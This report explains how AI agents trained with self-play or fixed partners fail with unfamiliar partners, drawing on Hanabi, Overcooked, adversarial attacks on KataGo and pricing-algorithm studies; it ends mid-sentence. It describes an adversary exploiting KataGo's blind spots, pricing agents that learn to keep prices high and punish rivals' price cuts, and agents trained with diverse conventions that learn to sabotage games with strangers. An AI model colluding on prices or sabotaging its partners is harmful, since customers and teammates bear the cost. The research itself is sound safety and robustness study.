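# Distribution shift between the training and deployment social environments of AI agents

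## What is an agent's social environment, and how does it change on deployment?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal. Examples include programs that play card games, self-driving cars, and language models that book travel or edit software. Most agents act among others: people, animals, ordinary programs, and AI agents from other companies. These others, and the way they behave, make up the agent's social environment. Developers train and test an agent in one social environment and release it into another. This difference can change how well and how safely the agent works, even when the agent itself has not changed.

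Waymo, Tesla and Wayve develop their vehicles independently, but the vehicles have to coordinate when they meet on the road. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, along with one from programming, where tools such as Cursor let agents that run on different companies' language models write code together.

### The basic terms

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. The agent usually learns this rule through training, which adjusts the policy to raise the return, a score that measures how well each episode went. A partner is any other actor whose behaviour affects the agent's results, whether a teammate or a rival bidder.

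The easiest partner to supply is another copy of the agent. Training or testing an agent with copies of itself is self-play. Cross-play puts together agents that learned separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual measure for a two-player game. Take two pairs of players, A and B, each of which trained together. Seat A's first player with B's second, then B's first player with A's second, and average the two returns:

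$$\text{cross-play}(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{2}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and the subscript marks the seat. If average self-play scores are much higher than average cross-play scores, the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. In most of the game research, the "separate" agents come from the same code, run again from a different random starting point, so they are strangers to each other only in a fairly limited sense.

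Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which such differences arise naturally. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals and then has to find them in slides from another. Nobody in that example reacts to the model. With agents, part of the shift can lie in the other actors, and it helps to keep that part separate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) does so by splitting every test scenario into a substrate (the rules and dynamics of the setting) and a background population (the other players). If the population changes and the substrate stays the same, the shift is purely social.

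### Who stands in for the others during training

A developer cannot bring the whole public into a training run, so something else has to take its place.

Recorded behaviour is the most familiar substitute for live interaction. Language models learn first from stored text. Driving and game-playing agents can learn by behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to choose the same action as the recorded person or agent in the same situation. A log shows what people did among whoever was there at the time, but not what they would have done with the new agent present. If the agent brakes early, the recorded driver behind it carries on exactly as before. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to the later stages of development, where companies tune a model against a frozen reward model (a learned scorer that stands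 in for human judgement) and measure it on a fixed set of tests. None of these targets adapts when the agent improves. This is a position paper, and its phrase "the dominant paradigm" makes a varied industry sound too uniform, but the point about logs and fixed tests holds whoever uses them.

Copies of the agent respond to what it does, but they add little variety because a copy tends to share the agent's habits, blind spots and private signals. Developers still have a commercial reason to use copies. Hayler and colleagues note that a provider may want a model to work well with other instances of itself, as subagents inside one product.

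Simulated people, now usually language models playing a customer, colleague or opponent, respond to the agent and can also vary, but only in ways their designers thought of. Smith and colleagues describe a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that put entrants' agents among simulated co-players in settings such as haggling and collective action by workers. The organisers designed the co-players' strategies "based intuitively on common patterns of human behavior", including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. A real person may mix such patterns in a single negotiation, for example by being stubborn about the price but generous about the delivery date, and may also be distracted throughout.

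Sometimes an agent practises a task alone, with no substitute for the partners it will have on deployment. If other people appear at all, they have no goals or memory and cannot answer back. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that today's AI systems "are developed and tested in isolation". That was too broad even then, because the Concordia multi-agent contest had already taken place, but testing an agent alone is still easier when it can finish the task by itself.

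### Performance as an average over partners

An agent does not have one success rate. It has a rate with each type of partner, and the overall figure depends on how often each type turns up. Let $q_k$ be the share of encounters that involve partner type $k$, and let $J(\pi,k)$ be the expected result of policy $\pi$ with that type. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_k q_k\,J(\pi,k)$$

The idea comes directly from Koh and colleagues, who treat training and test data as mixtures of the same set of domains, with weights that can differ. Researchers on ad hoc teamwork score agents in much the same way. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The objective in *ROTATE* (2025) is the return over teammates that an evaluator draws from a stated distribution.

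An invented example shows how much the mix of customers can matter. A shop's service agent resolves 90% of requests from customers who explain clearly what they want and 40% of requests from vague customers. If 95% of the simulated customers in training are clear but only 60% of the real ones are, the agent's overall resolution rate falls from 87.5% in training to 70% in the shop.

| Customer type | Success rate | Share in training | Share in deployment |
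|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 95% | 60% |
| Vague | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| **Overall success** | | **87.5%** | **70%** |

The training figure is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.875, and the deployment figure is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70. The agent serves each type as well as before, so the 17.5-point loss is due entirely to the change in the mix, and equals the 35-point change multiplied by the 50-point gap between the types. A developer who had recorded results by type could have seen the weakness before release, and could have calculated the 70% using only a count of real customers of each type.

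For that reason, Koh and colleagues typically judge a model by its score on the group where it does worst when the proportions of the groups may change. In their satellite-image dataset, where the task is to identify how land is used, a model scored 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. A single average would not show this gap. In the invented shop, the worst-group score is 40% both before and after release.

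However, the shop cannot identify the cause of a drop from its overall success rate alone. If it sees only a fall to 70%, the mix of customers may have changed as in the table, or the mix may still be 95 to 5 with success among clear customers down to about 72%, which gives the same total. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates three descriptions of a shift: what changes, when it changes, and what an observer then sees in the data or the agent's performance. A drop in performance belongs to the third.

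### How the social environment can change

**A different mix of familiar types.** In the shop's case, every type appears in training and only their proportions change on deployment, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. This is the easiest kind to handle because the developer can measure each $J(\pi,k)$ in advance.

**Types the agent has never met.** When a new type appears, overall success depends partly on a success rate that nobody has measured. If a tenth of the shop's requests start to come from customers' own AI assistants, with the other nine tenths still split 60 to 40, overall success could lie anywhere from 63% to 73%, and the old tests cannot narrow the range. The consequences can be far worse than a lost sale. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a self-driving car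 hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify a pedestrian crossing the street outside a normal crosswalk. The car was familiar with pedestrians, but not with ones who crossed there. Hammond and colleagues worry that a bargaining agent that has met too narrow a range of negotiating tactics may be overconfident and badly misjudge what a new counterpart will accept. New types are not always clearly distinct from a changed mix of familiar ones, since a type may appear in training so rarely that the agent learns almost nothing from it.

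The number of partners an agent has matters even when their type stays the same. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one language model, each aware that the others were copies, could coordinate in a single round without communicating. It compared their results with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In two-player games, the commercial models and several open ones did better than the equilibrium in most types of game. In team games, most models did worse than the equilibrium once each player had three possible actions. The make-up of a group also matters. Smith and colleagues ran their agents both as "residents", whose strategy was in the majority, and as "visitors", whose strategy was in the minority and who had to fit in with the others.

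Deployed agents can have longer relationships than they had in training, where episodes have a fixed maximum length and everyone starts afresh after each one. A returning customer remembers earlier visits, but a policy trained only with partners who had no memory of past episodes has had no incentive to protect its reputation. Direct evidence is thin, but Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which repeated play, together with self-critique, made language-model agents more aggressive bargainers in a simple negotiation game. This at least suggests that an agent's behavior in a first encounter is a poor guide to how it will behave later in the relationship.

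**Partners who respond to the agent.** Customers learn which phrases get them a refund, and competitors retrain their agents. This is endogenous shift, a change in others' behaviour that the agent's deployment causes. Unlike the other changes, it violates an assumption behind the formula. Koh and colleagues assume that each domain has a fixed distribution, so only the weights change. Once partners react, both $q_k$ and $J(\pi,k)$ depend on $\pi$, and a policy that looks better on paper can lead to a worse set of partners.

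Plaut thinks that more varied training probably helps but can't prevent this problem entirely, because no training run covers every situation in an open setting and new kinds of situations keep arising after training ends. Varied training also can't give an agent a policy that works best with every teammate if no such policy exists. In an example from *ROTATE*, one teammate always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second. Any policy the agent follows will do worse with at least one of them than the best policy for that teammate would.

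### New pairings and new agents

"Unfamiliar partner" covers two situations of very different difficulty. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, drew the distinction with a graph in which each dot is an agent and each line joins two agents that have interacted. Alice and Bob both appear in the training data, each with other opponents, but never with each other. A test on a match between Alice and Bob adds a line to the graph and no dots, and the paper calls success there weak generalisation. Charlie and Davis do not appear in the training data at all. A test on their matches adds dots as well as lines, and success there is strong generalisation. (A companion paper, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs*, uses "intermediate" for what the first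 calls "weak".)

Grover and colleagues trained 25 simulated wrestling robots and tested whether descriptions of their policies could predict the outcome of matches. A neural network produced each description, a short list of numbers, from an episode of the robot's play. This network, rather than an acting agent, had to generalise. Across three versions of the method, accuracy was 67% to 73% for new pairings of known robots and 56% to 60% for new robots. Yet the descriptions of new robots clustered by individual about as tightly as those of known ones, so the network could apparently still tell new robots apart.

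The distinction also applies to acting agents, with two adjustments. First, in the strong test the network saw a few of Charlie's and Davis's matches against Alice and Bob beforehand, whereas zero-shot coordination means working successfully with an unfamiliar partner without any earlier training or communication with it. The developers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on how to play the particular game. Second, a partner can be known to the developers but not to the agent. When a laboratory runs cross-play between two agents that it trained separately, it knows both of them well, but neither agent has played with the other before.

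### When every agent behaves and the group does not

Not every failure in a new social setting is due to poor generalisation. Plaut argues that a system presumably did nothing bad in training, or nobody would have released it, so if it does something bad in use, the likely reason is some difference between training and use. But he also names cases this argument does not cover. One is harm that arises from the interaction of several agents, possibly including people, although each agent's behaviour is safe by itself. He grants that adding agents is a distribution shift, but if each agent still behaves safely when considered alone, nothing has misgeneralised in the usual sense.

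Trading programs are a clear example. One program that sells when a certain signal appears does no harm. If many programs follow similar strategies and respond to the same signal, they all sell together, even though each is behaving as it did in testing. Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of synchronisation can by itself make a market unstable.

Laboratory evidence for the category is weaker than it first appears. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) simulated how opinions spread among copies of nine language models, across a hundred pairs of opposing opinions, and found that populations of individually aligned agents could settle into stable misaligned states. This happened because agents were drawn towards the majority opinion, which competed with their model's own leaning. But an agent that drops its position because others disagree is behaving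 differently in a group than it did when tested alone, which is close to an ordinary failure to generalise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but acknowledges that the studies it draws on define alignment differently. One definition is simply that an agent follows its own default position. None of those studies establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

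Plaut's objection is sound, and it calls for two terms where writers often use one. From here on, a social shift is any difference between the partners an agent had in training or testing and those it has in use. They may differ in type, proportion, number, how long they have known the agent or how they respond to it. The term describes the agent's surroundings, not its performance. A failure to generalise occurs when the agent does worse with a partner, or behaves worse towards one, because its training did not prepare it for that partner or setting. The shop's fall to 70% reflects a social shift without any failure to generalise, since the agent was already failing three in five vague customers in the laboratory.

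## Why can an agent succeed with its training partners and fail with strangers?

The shop's agent handled vague customers badly from the start. It is harder to explain why an agent works perfectly with its training partners and then fails with an equally capable stranger. A small game called Cat and Dog, from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), shows how this happens. The payoffs below are the ones Hayler and colleagues use.

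### A game with two right answers

Alice and Bob play a game in which they share one score. Alice sees a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice can end the game with 1 point. She can remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal too. Or she can turn a light on or off without losing points, and Bob then sees only the light. Bob either guesses the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quits for half a point.

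"On" could mean cat or dog, and either rule earns the team 10 points every time if both players follow it. Removing the wall earns only 10 − 5 = 5. Training for the highest self-play score therefore favours a light convention, but which of the two it finds is random.

A rough model of the learning process shows how. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that an untrained Alice happens to switch the light on for a fraction $p$ of cats and a fraction $1-p$ of dogs. If Bob sees the light on and guesses "cat", he can expect

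$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

Quitting would give Bob 0.5, so guessing becomes worthwhile once $p$ is above 0.525. If Alice happens to turn the light on slightly more often for cats, Bob can learn that "on" means cat. Alice then does better by turning it on for every cat, which makes Bob's reading more reliable, and each keeps adapting to the other until they score 10 every time. If she had happened to lean the other way, they would have learned the opposite rule in the same way.

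Now take Alice from one training run and Bob from another.

| Alice's policy | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on for cat | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Light on for dog | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the two conventions are equally common, randomly paired players score 0 on average, which is worse than quitting at once. Removing the wall guarantees a score of 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees.

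Alice's best choice depends on $q$, the chance that Bob shares her convention. Signalling is worth $20q-10$ points, which is more than the wall's 5 points only if $q$ is above 0.75. Once self-play has settled on a convention, $q$ is 1, so Alice never has a reason to choose the wall. With a stranger, $q$ is 0.5, so the wall is the better choice. Further self-play makes her better at using her own convention but doesn't change $q$ with strangers. Language models could in principle work this out from the rules, but they often pick a light convention too.

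Hu and colleagues call the information Bob gets from seeing the animal "grounded" because it is true no matter who supplies it, whereas he can learn from the light only by assuming something about Alice.

### A division of labour can be a convention too

Agents that exchange no signals can also fail with strangers. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three simulated agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. After 100,000 episodes together, the team succeeded in 48% of test episodes. By then each agent had settled habits. In the run the paper describes in detail, the third agent took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes.

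The researchers then replaced two of the agents with simple programs that each went straight to one fixed landmark. These partners were about as predictable as partners can be, and the remaining agent only had to go to the free landmark. When that was the landmark it usually went to, the team succeeded in 65% to 78% of episodes, more often than the original trio. When it was one the agent had hardly ever covered in training, the success rate fell to between 2% and 5%. The other training runs showed a similar pattern.

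The agent had overfitted to its partners by learning a rule, "go to landmark 3", that worked only because of how those partners behaved. In training, this rule nearly always led to the same place as "go to whichever landmark the others leave free", so learning the second rule would have earned the agent little extra reward.

Shuffling the order in which an agent perceived its partners in each episode kept the agent from assuming that the partner in the first slot would head for a particular landmark. The agent then succeeded about as often with the fixed-goal programs as with its trained partners. A simple classifier could predict a partner's destination from the first layer of these agents' networks with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Training with several versions of each partner raised the success rate among trained partners but did not close the gap with strangers.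 Varied partners are still a promising remedy, but Matiisen and colleagues doubted that an automatic method for varying partners would ever produce any as rigid as their fixed-goal programs.

### Other-Play

If arbitrary choices cause the failure, a developer can try to train an agent to avoid them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces this idea with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together successfully settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point, so they never choose the tenth. Strangers who pick among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. Their best choice is the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can single out without prior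 agreement.

Other-Play changes the training objective so that the agent finds the tenth lever. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, meaning relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, where the superscripts mark the two seats. Other-Play looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

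where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy under one of them, chosen at random. In practice the agent still plays with a copy of itself, but the two copies see differently labelled versions of the game in each episode. Conventions that depend on labels stop working. In Cat and Dog, swapping "on" and "off" is a symmetry. With that swap in half the episodes, either light convention averages 0, and removing the wall becomes the best policy.

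Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers often use for this problem. The team tries to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order of rank, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Self-play produces conventions here too. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play the first card from the left.

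The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled them. It trained twelve agents with each of four variants of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the strongest learning method for the game at the time. In two of the variants, the agent also had to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
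| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than a fifth of a point, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. A developer who saw only the self-play scores would have had no reason to prefer any of the four. Card prediction alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did, although card prediction has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on grounded information.

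Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks. The trial was small and the players were casual, but the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. That score greatly overstated how well it would do with these players.

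Other-Play is limited because it needs a list of the game's symmetries and removes only conventions that break them. One Other-Play agent in the experiment used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are swapped. Other-Play can also leave conventions based on rank, since cards must be played in order and ranks are therefore not interchangeable. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to settle on hinting the rank of a playable card. This is still a convention, though an easy one to guess.

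Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues proposed a year later, does not need the symmetries. In its basic form, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random, but plans as if both players will act sensibly from now on. If Bob assumes Alice set the light at random, he learns nothing from it and would quit for half a point, so Alice does best by removing the wall. In Hanabi, off-belief learning scored 20.92 in self-play without conventions, about three points less than ordinary self-play. That gap is a fair estimate of how much conventions add to the score when partners share them.

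*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) has since reported a new best Hanabi cross-play score between runs of the same method. It used a standard training algorithm with a larger bonus for keeping the agent's choices random during training. But the bonus has to suit the game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to stop agents from forming incompatible conventions also appeared to stop them from coordinating at all.

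### Why self-play is safer against an opponent

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and theory explains much of that success. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be the agent's expected result when it follows policy $\pi$ and its opponent follows $\sigma$. Such a game has a value $v$, the result that the agent can secure even against the best possible opponent:

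$$v=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\sigma)$$

An exact equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ gives $J(\pi^*,\sigma)\ge v$ for every $\sigma$. The equilibrium opponent already does the agent as much harm as it can, so any other opponent leaves the agent no worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third averages zero against everyone, including someone who always plays rock and someone who knows the strategy in advance. This guarantee does not ensure that the agent will take full advantage of a weak opponent. It also covers only two players, since with three, two can combine against the third.

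Policies from different equilibria of these games can also be paired without either side doing worse. If two laboratories separately find exact equilibrium policies, each policy guarantees its side at least the value of the game, so a match between them produces exactly that value.

Cooperative games have no such protection. Both light conventions in Cat and Dog are equilibria, since neither player gains by changing policy alone, but the team loses 10 points if each player follows a different convention. A partner that departs from its equilibrium policy can hurt the whole team, whereas an opponent that does so can only hurt itself. Mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, carry the same risk. For example, a seller that keeps its prices high does well if its rival does too, but badly if the rival undercuts it.

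### The limit of the guarantee: Go

The guarantee applies to exact equilibria, and nobody has computed one for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. A program that learns through self-play reaches at best an approximation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) investigated how badly an opponent could exploit the difference between that approximation and an exact equilibrium.

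Researchers trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing itself. The adversary trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for the move it rated highest in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked that with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

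Go programs search ahead before each move, and the usual measure of this search is the number of "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is stronger than any human player, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary was not a strong player in general, since human amateurs could beat it.

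One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other self-play programs share the weakness to some extent. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it began winning again, taking 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with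 a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
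| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows differ in the amount of search and in the effort that went into each attack, so they are not a ranking. Search matters a lot for some attacks: against the program that had been through nine rounds, another attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. No defence held against every new attacker, and most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations easy to handle once someone has explained the idea.

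Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way may rarely explore the positions it evaluates wrongly. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparable program with another method.

These experiments measure the worst case, because very few strangers can practise against a frozen copy of the agent they will face. Wang and colleagues report that nobody was known to have exploited these weaknesses before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Self-play worked very well for KataGo against opponents who were not looking for its blind spots. The Hanabi agents did much worse, failing with partners who were trying to help them. Defending KataGo against any one fixed attack also took few resources,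 but it remained vulnerable to opponents who kept learning after it had stopped.

### When failing with strangers helps the public

Companies increasingly let software set their prices, and economists worry that these programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which two pricing algorithms learn together and researchers then measure the prices the same pair charges. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tests each algorithm against a rival from a different training run.

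They simulated two sellers that set prices again and again, each seeing both prices from the previous round. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has proved in each situation. The outcome measure was a collusion index,

$$M=\frac{P-P_N}{P_C-P_N}$$

where $P$ is the sellers' average profit, $P_N$ is the profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round of competition, and $P_C$ is the profit if the two acted as one monopolist. An index of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

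With their training partners, the algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on the index, depending on the sellers' costs. They had also learned to enforce the high prices. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. The index fell to about zero when an algorithm was paired with a stranger that had the same costs and had learned in the same way from a different random start. When the stranger had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average.

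The cause is the same as in Cat and Dog. A repeated pricing game has many strategies that can support a high price, and each pair had found its own. Two pairs that charged identical prices could punish a price cut in different ways. After a swap, each algorithm faced reactions that its strategy was not built for, and the new pair ended up with outcomes that neither had reached in training. The algorithms clearly fail to generalise in terms of profit, but customers pay less as a result.

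High prices can return in two ways. If the algorithms keep learning in the market, collusion largely recovers. But the original training took over 2 million rounds on average, and relearning was also slow, so Eschenbaum and colleagues think few firms could wait that long. The other way is to give the algorithms less information. When each could see only its own last price, the index was almost the same with strangers as in training, though it was high only for some cost levels. Such an algorithm cannot retaliate against a rival's price cut because it cannot see it, so "collusion" may not be the right word, but customers would still pay the high price. The researchers conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

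This evidence comes from two simulated sellers with a very simple learning method, so it cannot show how common collusion is in real markets, but it does show that results from training partners can greatly overstate the danger. Tests with strangers can also understate it. The economist Joseph Harrington has discussed testing pricing algorithms by feeding them simulated inputs, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) objects that such tests may reveal little about how the algorithms respond to inputs that first appear in the market. An algorithm that competes with every stranger in a regulator's test could still keep prices high with its training partner if the firm's main rival had bought that partner.

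## Can an agent learn to work with people it has never met?

Other-Play and off-belief learning remove arbitrary conventions from an agent's play. This suits a partner who also has no conventions, but people bring habits to a shared task. They pause, make mistakes and change their minds halfway through. Most researchers who want agents to work with people therefore change what the agent encounters in training.

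### Training with a model of a person

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version with five kitchen layouts that later studies have reused. In one layout, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central block and get in each other's way unless they go in the same direction.

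The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout, split the recordings in two and trained a behavioural clone on each half. They used the first clone as a training partner and the second to stand in for an unfamiliar person in tests. The agent practised with copies of itself at first, then more and more with the first clone, and learned by trial and error which actions earned the most points. Agents trained only by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the second clone. Agents that had practised with the first clone did much better with the second.

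In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, but people used both. The agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to circle in one particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent beat the self-play agents in three layouts and roughly tied with the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people learned the self-play agent's habits and adapted to them, which a fixed clone cannot do. If so, the simulation exaggerated how badly self-play agents would score with people, and the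 human scores partly hid these agents' failure to adapt, because team scores don't show which partner adapted.

The clone may also have helped merely by being erratic, since an erratic partner puts the agent in more varied situations, whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because a population of agents that trained together did no better than self-play, but they could not rule it out. The clones imitated people imperfectly. They sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action when that happened. The recordings also left out very low-scoring games, so the clones learned from fairly competent players. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared such clones with the recorded players and found that the clones did not cover the full range of ways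 people had divided the cooking and delivering.

### Many partners, including bad ones

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether enough variety among artificial partners could replace the human recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each on its own and from a different random starting point. Keep three versions of each: the untrained agent, the version that scored about half as much as the finished one, and the finished one.
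2. Freeze all 96 versions, then train a new agent that plays with a randomly chosen one in each episode.

The new agent therefore learns to maximise

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96}J(\pi,k)$$

which is the average over partner types from the start of this report, with equal weights. The 32 separate runs supply different conventions, and the earlier versions supply different levels of skill at no extra training cost. Since the partners are frozen, they can't learn to accommodate the new agent, so it has to accommodate them.

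An agent that has practised only with experts has rarely seen a partner stand still or leave a pot two-thirds full. Strouse and colleagues measured how much this matters by training a second agent with only the 32 finished partners. They tested both agents with three populations that neither had met in training and scored them by average deliveries per episode.

| Test partners | How the researchers built them | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
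|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | Behavioural cloning on half of the recorded human games | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 60 agents: 5 random starts, 4 network designs, 3 levels of training | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | The untrained agents from 5 new random starts | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Without weak partners in training, the agent was almost useless to an unskilled partner, and its deliveries with the human clone fell by more than half. Increasing the number of training partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the human clone from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

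The three test populations differ in how unfamiliar they are. The human clone was a new kind of partner, whereas the untrained and self-play agents were new individuals of a mostly familiar kind, because they came from the same learning method as the training partners.

In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute episodes with a variety of agents and earned ten cents per dish. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population or with a human clone. People also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). Part of the reason may be that people stood still for most of each episode, which trained agents rarely do when playing together but untrained partners often do. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used the two pots about equally, as people did, whereas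 the other agents strongly favoured one.

The result doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. The clone-trained agent learned from a single clone, and Strouse and colleagues had about a third less recorded play per layout than Carroll and colleagues. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining human-like partners with varied ones might work better than either. The game also makes the agent's task easier. Both players earn money for the same soups, so the agent never has to work out what its partner wants, and an episode ends before trust or resentment could matter much.

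Agents trained from different random starts may still learn the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore trained partners to score well with themselves but badly with each other. Agents trained this way can learn to sabotage games with strangers, so the method, CoMeDi, includes a safeguard against it. In a study where 25 people played in Coordination Ring, the convention found by ordinary self-play suited only about half of the situations in which conventions mattered. An agent that had learned several conventions scored slightly higher with these people than an expert human partner did.

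### New kitchens instead of new partners

An agent can know many kinds of partner and still be lost in a different room. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept a single partner, the agent itself, and varied the kitchen. Their generator can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable layouts, and the agent trains across them:

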